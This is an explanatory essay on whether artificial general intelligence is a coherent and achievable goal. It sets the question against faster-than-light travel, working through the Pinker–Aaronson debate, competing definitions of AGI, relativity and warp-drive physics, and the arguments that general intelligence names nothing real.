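# Is AGI a coherent and achievable target, or as unrealistic as faster-than-light travel?

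## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, as opposed to a program that only plays chess or translates text. Several companies have made it their goal. Some critics think it is very far off, others think the term does not refer to anything, and a few compare it with perpetual motion or faster-than-light travel. That comparison can mean several things, and a 2022 dispute between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates how those meanings differ.

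*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes a short essay by Pinker, with a reply, on superintelligence, meaning a machine far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Pinker had called the idea incoherent. He explained that although we can define superintelligence, and might even recognise it on sight, that does not make it "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable", since we can also define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle. He also compared it to Superman's powers, such as flight, X-ray vision and super-speed, which are easy to list but which no single physiology produces together.

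Aaronson instead used "coherent" to mean roughly "we could recognize it if we saw it", and by that definition Pinker's examples differ in kind. A perpetual motion machine is coherent because people would recognize one, even though physics presumably rules it out, whereas a square circle is incoherent. So if Pinker granted that we could recognize a superintelligence, he had given up his objection to the concept and was now making a claim about the world.

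Pinker answered that recognition is a poor test, because someone could claim that they would recognise a square circle by its four equal perpendicular sides and by all its points lying at the same distance from the centre. Aaronson partly agreed. He conceded that one could call the square circle a perfectly coherent concept that logic prevents from ever matching anything, but said that an employee whose boss wanted one by morning would still have to ask what the boss meant. Pinker's objection is fair, and we can meet it by calling a concept coherent only if it is both free of contradiction and clear enough that we could recognise an instance. The square circle then fails because it is contradictory, even if someone claims they could recognise one.

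### Three ways to be unrealistic

With the word defined that way, "AGI is unrealistic" could mean that AGI is incoherent, that it is coherent but not physically realisable because the laws of nature forbid it, or that it is physically realisable but not feasible because people could never obtain the resources and knowledge to build it. Pinker gave an example of something realisable but not feasible, the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people foresaw in the 1960s. He wrote that we will almost certainly never have them because they would be "formidably difficult and for dubious benefit", not because of physics.

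Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence. To show that AGI is incoherent, a critic has to derive a contradiction from the definition, or show that people who agreed on everything a machine does still couldn't settle whether it counts as AGI, even in the clearest cases. Engineering setbacks don't bear on whether the concept is coherent.

Showing that something is physically impossible requires a law of nature and an argument that the law rules it out. Perpetual motion machines fail because energy is conserved. Without that law, the long record of failed inventors would show only that building one is hard. Faster-than-light travel is easy to describe and would be easy to recognise, and the objection to it also comes from physics, in this case relativity. The physicist Stephen Wolfram (2012), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, guessed that such travel is "outright impossible in the way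 we currently think about it", while AI, "with some footnotes about what it means", would come gradually. He gave no argument for either guess, but he clearly treated them as separate questions.

Feasibility depends on costs, incentives and the state of knowledge, so judgments about it can go out of date. In 2022, Pinker used driving as his test case. He had expected AI to surpass human drivers years earlier, but now thought this was years if not decades away. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, which makes Pinker's example much weaker.

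The claims also differ in how much they settle. If AGI is incoherent, physics and budgets don't matter, and if physics forbids it, budgets don't matter. But a coherent idea may still be physically impossible, and a possible machine may never be worth building. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult sums. The sceptic could rightly warn engineers with a century of work ahead of them that even one of these tasks would be very hard, but that would not show that the idea of the device was incoherent.

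### From superintelligence to AGI

All this concerned superintelligence, which goes further than AGI. In an early definition from 1964, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, as quoted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who say AGI mean superintelligence. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

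The three-way division applies to AGI unchanged, as does Pinker's complaint that a list of abilities is no evidence of one thing behind them. Pinker had made this complaint about AGI by name a month earlier, calling the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" in an essay hosted in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). His doubt about incentives also applies, as he questions why anyone would duplicate a whole human when separate tools for driving, translation and protein folding would serve.

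The comparison with perpetual motion fits AGI poorly. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Aaronson had to argue that human brains are nowhere near the physical limit. He pointed out that the width of the birth canal and a tight energy supply constrained them, and that evolution never selected them for algebraic number theory. AGI requires no such extrapolation, because human brains already show that matter can be organised to produce human breadth of ability. This does not yet prove that a computer can do the same. When Aaronson imagined an Einstein simulated on a computer and sped up a thousandfold, he said he was assuming the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation.

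### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He meant systems that were at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require them to be conscious.

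Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the term. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends by email, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later, someone pointed out that Gubrud had used the term first. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor, a statistical measure of how far people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. But he thought the word "general" was imperfect, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, therefore never took it to mean unlimited ability, so the objection that no mind can solve every problem doesn't apply to what he was proposing.

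The term moved from a small research community into business with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's wording has varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, mentions AGI twice without defining it. At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent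 Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Three families of definition

Most definitions in use belong to one of three families. Gubrud's is based on breadth, and requires a machine to do the range of intellectual work that people can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic performance. The third family, which includes the definition used by ARC Prize, is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI.

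The same machine can meet one definition and fail the other. A system that does most office jobs better than the staff, but needs months of retraining whenever a job changes, might satisfy the charter but would fail as a learner. A system that picks up any new task as fast as a bright child, but has so far learned almost nothing, would qualify as a learner but not under the charter, because it could do almost no economically valuable work yet.

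People disagree about real systems in much the same way. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, which is nearly the opposite of a model trained on much of the internet.

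Details matter even within one family of definitions. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had warned that a near-perfect score should not count as proof of AGI. Economic definitions raise a similar problem, because the result depends on how reliable the system must be. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Astra's span of independent work falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The charter does not specify a success rate.

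The word "general" is ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to be trained for any task, and its performance on data unlike its training data. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, and that the disagreement is partly about values, since defining AGI by economic value assumes a view of what AI research is for. This disagreement is a strong reason to distrust any claim about AGI that comes without a definition, but a weaker reason to call the idea incoherent, because several people can each mean something definite by a word without meaning the same thing.

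### What "computable" means

Some arguments against AGI are mathematical and depend on the Turing machine, a precisely defined, idealised computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a fixed table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. To add one to a binary number, for instance, the head starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

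A problem is computable if some such table of rules gives the right answer to every instance of it in a finite number of steps. Laptops and data centres are faster than a Turing machine, but they cannot solve any problem that it cannot. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can do anything a person could do by following definite rules with pencil and paper. Some well-posed problems are not computable. For example, Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

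A problem can also be computable but take too long to solve. A method that tries every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every method for solving it needs time that grows too fast to be practical. Finding one slow method doesn't show that a problem is intractable, because a faster method may avoid the search. Ruling out AGI on mathematical grounds therefore requires showing that human thinking includes something uncomputable, or that matching it by computer is intractable.

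### Four positions

Pinker and others think "general intelligence" is only a label for many separate mechanisms that serve separate goals. Another group accepts that human intelligence is real but argues that no computer could match it, because computation either cannot do what brains do or cannot do it in any usable time. Aaronson and many physicalists, who think minds are wholly physical, argue that AGI is possible because brains exist, and that we lack only the engineering to build it. Still others consider "AGI" a vague but meaningful term, like "adult", which has no sharp boundary but many clear cases on either side.

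## Why faster-than-light travel is ruled out, and what a similar case against AGI would need

Physicists can define faster-than-light travel exactly and name the theory that forbids it, special relativity, so the case against it sets a demanding standard for other claims of impossibility. The theory, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, raises two separate obstacles. The first is the energy needed to speed up anything that has mass. The second concerns cause and effect, and would apply even to a signal with no mass.

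### The energy cost of approaching light speed

An object of mass m moving at speed v has energy

E = γmc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. For an object at rest γ is 1, which leaves the familiar E = mc². At 0.99c, v²/c² is 0.9801, so γ is 1/√0.0199, or about 7.1. At 0.9999c, γ is about 70.7. The last 1% of extra speed has multiplied the energy by ten, and going on to 0.999999c would multiply it by ten again.

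The object already has part of that energy at rest, so accelerating it takes (γ − 1)mc². For a one-tonne spacecraft, reaching 0.99c takes about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly what the world uses in a year. Reaching 0.9999c takes more than ten times as much. As v approaches c, the quantity under the square root shrinks towards zero and γ grows without limit, so no finite amount of energy is enough to reach c.

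Particle accelerators test this formula every day they run. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva gives each proton around 7,000 times its rest energy, and the protons still travel about three metres a second slower than light.

The limit restricts travellers less than it seems to, because moving clocks run slow by the same factor γ. A crew flying at 0.9999c to a star ten light years away would age about 52 days on the way, while just over ten years passed on Earth. They would still arrive after a light beam that left with them.

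Some physicists have imagined particles called tachyons that always move faster than light. Such particles would never accelerate past the speed of light, so the energy argument doesn't rule them out. Nobody has found one, and their existence would still raise the problem of cause and effect.

### A signal that arrives before it leaves

Suppose someone sends a signal at 2c to a station two light years away. By the sender's clocks the journey takes one year. To find out when the signal arrives for an observer in steady motion, relativity supplies a conversion rule, part of what physicists call the Lorentz transformation:

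t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for the sender, and t′ is its time for the moving observer. Time is in years and distance is in light years. Suppose the observer moves at 0.8c in the same direction as the signal, so that γ is 1/0.6. The signal is sent at t = 0 and x = 0, which gives t′ = 0. It arrives at t = 1 and x = 2, which gives t′ = (1 − 1.6)/0.6 = −1. For this observer, the signal arrives one year before it is sent. The rule already allows for the time light takes to reach the observer, so this isn't an illusion caused by that delay.

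A signal at or below light speed covers at most one light year per year, so the term vx/c² stays smaller than t and every observer agrees that the signal was sent before it arrived.

If only one observer dated events in an odd order, it might do no harm. But under relativity, the same laws hold for all steadily moving observers, so if the sender can signal at 2c, anyone else can too. A spaceship flying away from the sender at 0.9c could pass the station just as the signal arrives and reply at 2c by its own measurements. By the same rule, the reply would reach the sender about five and a half months before the original signal left, so the sender could read it and then decide not to send anything.

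Einstein worked through an example of this kind in 1907. He found no logical contradiction in it, but thought it conflicted with experience so thoroughly that it showed such signals to be impossible. In 1970 the physicists Gregory Benford, David Book and William Newcomb turned it into a contradiction. One person agrees to send a message at three o'clock only if none has arrived by one o'clock, and a partner answers any three o'clock message so that the answer arrives at one. The three o'clock message is therefore sent only if it isn't sent. Supposing that one special frame of reference governs the signals would avoid the contradiction, but it would also give up a founding principle of relativity.

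### Loopholes in general relativity

Einstein's later theory, general relativity, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. It keeps the speed limit, but only locally, so nothing can overtake a light beam travelling right beside it. The distance between two places can still change, and the expansion of the early universe could separate two observers much faster than light even though neither outran light nearby. Alcubierre (1994) borrowed this idea from cosmology in *The warp drive*, which describes a bubble in which space contracts ahead of a spaceship and expands behind it.

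Physicists describe such a geometry with a metric, a formula for the separation between neighbouring events. With distances in units where c = 1, Alcubierre's is

ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

where v is the speed of the bubble and f is a function equal to 1 at its centre and close to 0 far away. Outside the bubble, f vanishes and the formula describes the ordinary flat spacetime of special relativity. At the centre, a ship carried along with the bubble has dx = v dt, so the bracket is zero and only −dt² remains. The ship's clock therefore keeps pace with clocks at home, and the crew float as if in free fall, however large v is.

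If the bubble speeds up at a rate a for half the trip and slows down at the same rate for the other half, a journey of distance D takes about 2√(D/a). At an acceleration of 16 light years per year per year, reaching a star four light years away would take about one year. That is about fifteen times the acceleration of gravity on Earth, but the crew would not feel it.

The difficulty lies in what would have to fill the bubble's wall. Einstein's equations connect the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it, and one can solve them in either direction. *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* (2019) points out that any geometry at all solves the equations if matter can be whatever that geometry requires. Writing down a warp bubble is therefore no evidence that one could exist. For his own bubble, Alcubierre calculated an energy density of

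−(1/8π) × (v²ρ²/4r²) × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the bubble's centre and ρ the distance from its line of travel. Since every factor after the minus sign is a square, the result can never be positive, and it is negative through most of the wall. Ordinary matter has positive energy density. Physicists express this expectation in several "energy conditions", of which the most intuitive is the weak energy condition, which says that no observer ever measures a negative energy density.

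Wormholes, which are tunnels joining distant regions of space, need the same kind of material. In *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) trace the idea back through the "bridge" that Einstein and Nathan Rosen proposed as a model of elementary particles. Michael Morris and Kip Thorne later found that only matter breaking an energy condition could hold a wormhole's throat open for people to travel through. In *Superluminal travel requires negative energies*, Olum proved more generally that faster-than-light travel implies negative energy, given a careful definition of such travel and a technical assumption about spacetime. Shoshany and Snodgrass (2023) argue in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* that the assumption fails for many warp drives, including Alcubierre's, so Olum's proof doesn't settle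 the question by itself.

*Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel* calls the energy conditions assumptions that nobody has proved in general, so they aren't laws of nature in the way that relativity is. Quantum fields break some of them. Alcubierre cited the Casimir effect, in which two metal plates very close together produce a small negative energy density between them. He concluded that the need for exotic matter didn't necessarily rule out his drive.

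But a small negative energy between plates is far from enough for a warp bubble. Barzegar and colleagues cite a calculation by Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford that applied quantum limits on negative energy to a faster-than-light bubble. In that calculation, the bubble needed an absurdly large amount of negative energy, in walls not much thicker than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Later designs need much less.

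Other problems appear only above light speed. *Exploring Particle Geodesics in a Warp Drive Spacetime* (2026) describes a horizon between the ship and the outer layers of its bubble, which would prevent the crew from steering freely. The negative-energy matter in those layers would also have to move faster than light. Quantum effects would destabilise any faster-than-light bubble. The paradox of early replies also returns. Shoshany and Snodgrass wrote down an explicit geometry in which a traveller takes one warp drive out and another back, and gets home before leaving.

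### What recent warp-drive papers claim

Several papers since 2021 have announced "physical" warp drives, but most concern travel slower than light and so do not weaken the light-speed limit. *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (Bobrick and Martire, 2021) presented a model with positive energy that works only below light speed. It also showed that any warp drive is a shell of ordinary or exotic material coasting at some speed, so it needs a separate means of propulsion.

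Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, went further and described a drive that they say meets all the energy conditions. It too travels slower than light, at constant speed, and they did not model how it would accelerate. Barzegar and colleagues dispute this result, arguing that the shell of matter from which the construction starts isn't a solution of Einstein's equations. Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, notes that tests of the geometry alone can't settle that disagreement.

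Erik Lentz claimed that a faster-than-light drive could be made from conventional matter. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) contrasted this claim with theorems showing that very general classes of warp drive must break the weak energy condition, and found that Lentz's drive breaks it too. Such mistakes are easy to make because the condition must hold for every possible observer, and a region can have positive energy density for one observer but negative for another moving quickly through it. Le examined four well-known designs and found forbidden energy in the walls of each. In one, checking only the standard set of observers missed about 73% of the violations of the weak energy condition in the sampled wall.

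Some disagreement remains. Le mentions a proposal by Huey for a faster-than-light drive built from infinitely thin membranes, which falls outside the assumptions of the main theorems. Shoshany and Snodgrass suspect the violations come from the particular family of geometries people have studied, not from faster-than-light travel itself. On the other side, Buchert and Frackowiak (2026), in *Novel Realizations of Warp Drive Spacetimes as Solutions of General Relativity*, object that Alcubierre simply imposed the shape of his bubble. When they let a bubble with the same starting shape evolve under an alternative assumption about its motion, it became unstable. Barzegar and colleagues think warp drives are useful as thought experiments for understanding general relativity, but warn against using them to speculate about technology.

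The case against faster-than-light travel is therefore very strong in flat spacetime, where it follows from special relativity, which has passed a century of tests. In curved spacetime, it depends partly on energy conditions that physicists find plausible but cannot prove. Anyone who says AGI is as unrealistic as faster-than-light travel is claiming that the case against AGI has close to this level of support.

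### The comparisons critics have published

No prominent critic seems to have claimed in print that AGI is as unrealistic as faster-than-light travel. The closest published remark comes from Wolfram, who mentioned both but expected opposite outcomes for them. Critics of AGI and superintelligence have used other comparisons.

Pinker compares AGI with superpowers in the essay that Aaronson hosted. He argued that progress on some of Superman's abilities is no evidence about whether one being could have them all. Anabolic steroids increase strength and speed, but nobody can "scale" them into superpowers. Machines already fly and see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the concept of a "superpower" wouldn't help us understand any of them. Pinker wrote that we will almost certainly never meet a real Superman, because "he's defined by human imagination, not by an understanding of how things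 work".

Pinker objects that people who extrapolate to superintelligence have not said what mechanism would produce it. This objection appeals to no law of nature. It is a good reason to doubt a forecast, but it does not show that superintelligence is impossible, since people have often built devices that earlier generations could only imagine. Aaronson made this point in reply, writing that to someone from a few centuries ago, we already have superpowers, such as summoning any of several billion people onto a handheld screen. He also asked whether Pinker was really predicting that superintelligence would take thousands of years, which would be a claim about timing.

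Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, compared superintelligence to perpetual motion in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* in November 2025. He imagined a 1925 in which cars were already changing society and every large manufacturer was investing heavily to be the first to sell one that needs no fuel. He was thinking of the billions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was spending on superintelligence. Lawrence added in a footnote that the equivalent of perpetual motion is, strictly speaking, a "superintelligence singularity", a term that usually means runaway self-improvement. He had no doubt that AI would transform the world as much as the car did.

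Unlike Pinker, Lawrence pointed to a law, the second law of thermodynamics. It says that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never decreases in an isolated system, which is why an engine cannot run forever on the heat around it. Information seems to fall under the same law, because erasing it always gives off some heat. Lawrence hoped to find a comparable statement about intelligence and had just released a paper with a first mathematical framework for one, though he said the work was "clearly still a long way from its destination" and probably contained errors. He has therefore suggested where a prohibition might come from but has not derived one. Even if he did, it might not rule out AGI, because a limit on runaway self-improvement need not limit a machine with roughly human breadth of ability.

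Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also use the analogy of perpetual motion to argue that computers cannot match human intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AGI to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. This is a different criticism, because phlogiston turned out not to exist, whereas perpetual motion is a clear idea that physics forbids.

### Four tests for an impossibility claim

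The case against faster-than-light travel suggests four tests for any comparison of this kind. One is whether the thing has an exact definition. Without one, nobody can show that a law forbids it. In flat spacetime, a traveller goes faster than light if they beat a light beam to the same destination. Curved spacetime needs a more careful definition. Olum gave an example of a geometry that seems to allow faster-than-light travel but is actually flat, and he excluded such cases by requiring a path to reach its destination earlier than any neighbouring path.

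Another test, and the most important one, is whether a well-tested law forbids the proposed achievement. The prohibition must follow from the law by steps that someone can check, as the light-speed limit follows from the formula for γ.

An argument that something is impossible also fails if nature contains a single example of it, however well supported the law behind the argument seemed. Nobody has seen matter or a signal overtake light in a vacuum. Distant galaxies recede from us faster than light because space is expanding, but none of them outruns the light beside it.

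The remaining test is whether there has been partial progress. It is the easiest to misread, because progress counts against an impossibility claim only if it goes beyond what the supposed barrier would allow. Accelerators have pushed particles ever closer to c, but this is what the energy formula predicts, since each equal increase in speed takes more energy than the last and the speed never reaches c. Similarly, better bearings let a wheel spin for longer without bringing it any closer to producing energy from nothing. This test is also weaker than the others, because a possible invention may show no progress until someone has the right idea.

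### Laws and engineering judgements

Some past claims of impossibility have held up better than others, depending on what supported them. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy was relying on mechanical reasoning and long experience of failed designs. It was right, but only the later law explained why every possible design would fail.

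In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a different kind of claim when he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". His reasons were sound but limited. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so overall the process used much more energy than it produced.

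Rutherford was judging the one method he knew. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within weeks thought of another, a chain reaction in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up other nuclei. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

An engineering judgement can also look like a law of nature. In 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that practical flying machines were unlikely because a machine's weight grows with the cube of its size, while the wing area that holds it up grows only with the square. His geometry was correct and meant that simply enlarging a design would make flight harder, but his conclusion also depended on assumptions about engines and materials. The geometry did not rule out a fairly small aircraft with a light engine, and the Wright brothers flew one that December.

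| Claimed to be impossible or impractical | Exact definition? | Tested law forbids it? | Instance in nature? | Partial progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light travel | Yes | Yes in flat spacetime, less certain in curved | None known | None |
| Perpetual motion | Yes | Yes | None known | None |
| Atomic power, 1933 | Yes | No | Radioactive elements | Cockcroft and Walton's experiment |
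| Powered flight, 1903 | Yes | No | Birds | Gliders |

The mistaken sceptics in the table look careless partly because of hindsight. People remember Rutherford and Newcomb because they turned out to be wrong, and forget the many inventions that engineers dismissed and nobody ever built. The case against Pinker's example of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would also be weaker on these tests than the case against perpetual motion, yet he was right about them. So a claim about AGI that rests on engineering judgement may well be true, but only as a claim about feasibility.

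### What the tests ask of AGI

Anyone who calls AGI impossible has to choose a definition and fix its thresholds. Testing for "faster than light" takes only a clock and a finishing line, whereas OpenAI's charter definition of AGI requires a list of jobs, a standard of performance for each and a decision about what counts as "most". Olum's work on curved spacetime shows that a concept with this kind of problem can still be made precise. The critic has to show that this can't be done for AGI, or that every precise version leaves out what people meant by general intelligence.

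A critic who claims that a law forbids AGI has to name the result behind the claim and show each step from it to that conclusion. The result could be mathematical, if AGI would require solving an uncomputable or intractable problem, or physical, such as a limit on the heat that computation must give off. The steps must not depend on today's hardware or methods, as Newcomb's case shows. An argument that also ruled out human brains would have to be mistaken, because they do general intellectual work on about 20 watts.

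The comparison with faster-than-light travel is hardest for critics when it turns to examples in nature, because those same brains are an example of general intelligence. A critic can reply that a brain is not a computer, and that birds do not prove that every kind of machine can fly. This reply works only if the critic can identify something brains do that no artificial system could do, or that no computer could do if the claim is only about computers.

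Judging partial progress requires a measure and an account of what a barrier would look like on it. A critic who thinks AI systems resemble protons in an accelerator should be able to say at what level their abilities will stop rising, and why each gain should require more resources as they approach that level. An advocate must show that higher scores bring a system closer to general ability as defined, since steroids also make an athlete stronger without bringing him any closer to flying.

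## The view that general intelligence is not a real thing

Some critics think the case against AGI does not depend on physics, because "general intelligence" is not a real property that a machine could have or lack. How far their arguments succeed depends on whether "general" means able to solve any problem at all or able to do whatever people can do. Most definitions of AGI require only the second, but many of the objections target the first.

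### As many intelligences as goals

In the June 2022 essay that Aaronson hosted, Pinker complained that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular, because it leaves "smarter" unexplained. The mystical ones describe AGI as a kind of omniscience that can solve any problem. He added that no logician had ever set out what an ideal general intelligence would consist of.

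Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By using information he meant computing in ways that reflect how the world works, through logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. The definition has to mention a goal and an environment because whether an act is smart depends on both. A basketball tactic that is smart for a team trying to win under professional rules is stupid for a team trying to lose, and can be stupid under college rules. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system has to supply them, as natural selection did for people. No physical system can foresee everything in its world. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring "just better and better gadgets" rather than a wonder algorithm.

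There is some support for this view in biology. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses the term "intelligence pluralism" for views like Pinker's, and "realism" for the view that intelligence is one universal capacity. One of its examples is the desert ant, which crosses featureless ground and finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which directions. The same method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that an observer imposes the description "path planning", and that the ant and the human face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

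Pinker is right that intelligence depends on goals and environments, but it doesn't follow that each goal needs its own mechanism. A player who knows how to win a basketball game can use the same knowledge of passing and timing to lose one on purpose, and can switch to college rules after reading a list of the differences. The same brain handles both goals and both sets of rules, along with thousands of others, so it's reasonable to call its intelligence general. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from nearly the same idea as Pinker, but they saw the variety of goals and environments as the reason to measure generality. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

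Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but offered a sped-up Einstein as an example of something nearly anyone would call superintelligent. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He argued that Einstein was poor on parts of quantum physics and naive about world government, and that a faster Einstein would give the same bad advice sooner. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of intelligence as a substance that Einstein had a lot of. It is a much weaker objection to AGI, because a machine that matched Einstein at normal speed would have human breadth even if it made the same mistakes.

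Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues explain. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligence, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pluralists may have to drop the word and talk about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is. Someone who defines AGI by breadth can avoid most of this dispute, because listing things people do and checking whether a machine does each one as well doesn't require ranking ants, people and machines on one scale.

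### Phlogiston, the aether and words that name nothing

In October 2025, Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, called general intelligence "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". She wrote this in an online post, reproduced in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, that summed up the argument she had made that day at a Royal Society meeting in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper on machine intelligence. The post compares general intelligence to phlogiston and the aether, and argues that a richer scientific account can better explain whatever the concept once explained. In the abstract for a 2026 Santa Fe Institute seminar, she urged scientists to help delegitimise the concept in both research and policy.

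Phlogiston was a respectable theory for much of the eighteenth century. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl, who developed it early in the century, taught that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it in burning. This explained why a candle under a glass goes out (the air can hold no more phlogiston) and why heating ore with charcoal produces metal (the charcoal passes its phlogiston to the ore). But metals gain weight when they burn, which is odd if they are losing something. In the 1770s and 1780s Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning materials combine with part of the air, which he named oxygen, so chemists no longer needed phlogiston to explain these observations.

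The idea of the aether lasted longer. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light behaves like a wave and assumed it needed something to travel through, as sound needs air. If an aether filled space, the Earth would be moving through it, and the speed of light should differ slightly with direction. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and didn't find it. Einstein's special relativity later accounted for light without an aether, and physicists gradually stopped using the idea.

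Scientists had introduced both words to name whatever did a certain job, and a word like that refers to something only if something does the job, or comes close enough. Something can come close enough even when scientists are wrong about much of it. "Atom" originally meant a thing that cannot be divided, yet physicists who split atoms did not conclude that atoms had never existed. Heat is a closer parallel. Scientists once explained it by a fluid called caloric. When they found that caloric did not exist, they kept the concept of temperature, because thermometers had been measuring something real.

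So Vallor's comparison depends on what the term "general intelligence" is used for. The Third System's *Why are we looking forward to AGI*, by someone who watched recordings of the meeting, describes a speaker who called AGI as pointless as artificial phlogiston. In this account, the human mind is a set of specialised modules that together create an illusion of unity, and nobody who studies the mind still believes in general intelligence. That last claim goes too far, since some psychologists treat the g factor as a single real capacity. But if the modular picture is right, a single faculty of general intelligence that explains why people can do so many things would be very like phlogiston.

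The term "AGI" would fail as "phlogiston" did only if it meant a machine containing a faculty of general intelligence. Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's charter describe what the machine would do and mention no such faculty, so a machine made of a thousand separate modules could satisfy either. AGI is also a proposed machine, whereas chemists believed that phlogiston was already present in every log. In 1890, "heavier-than-air flying machine that carries a pilot wherever he steers" described nothing that existed, but it was still a clear goal.

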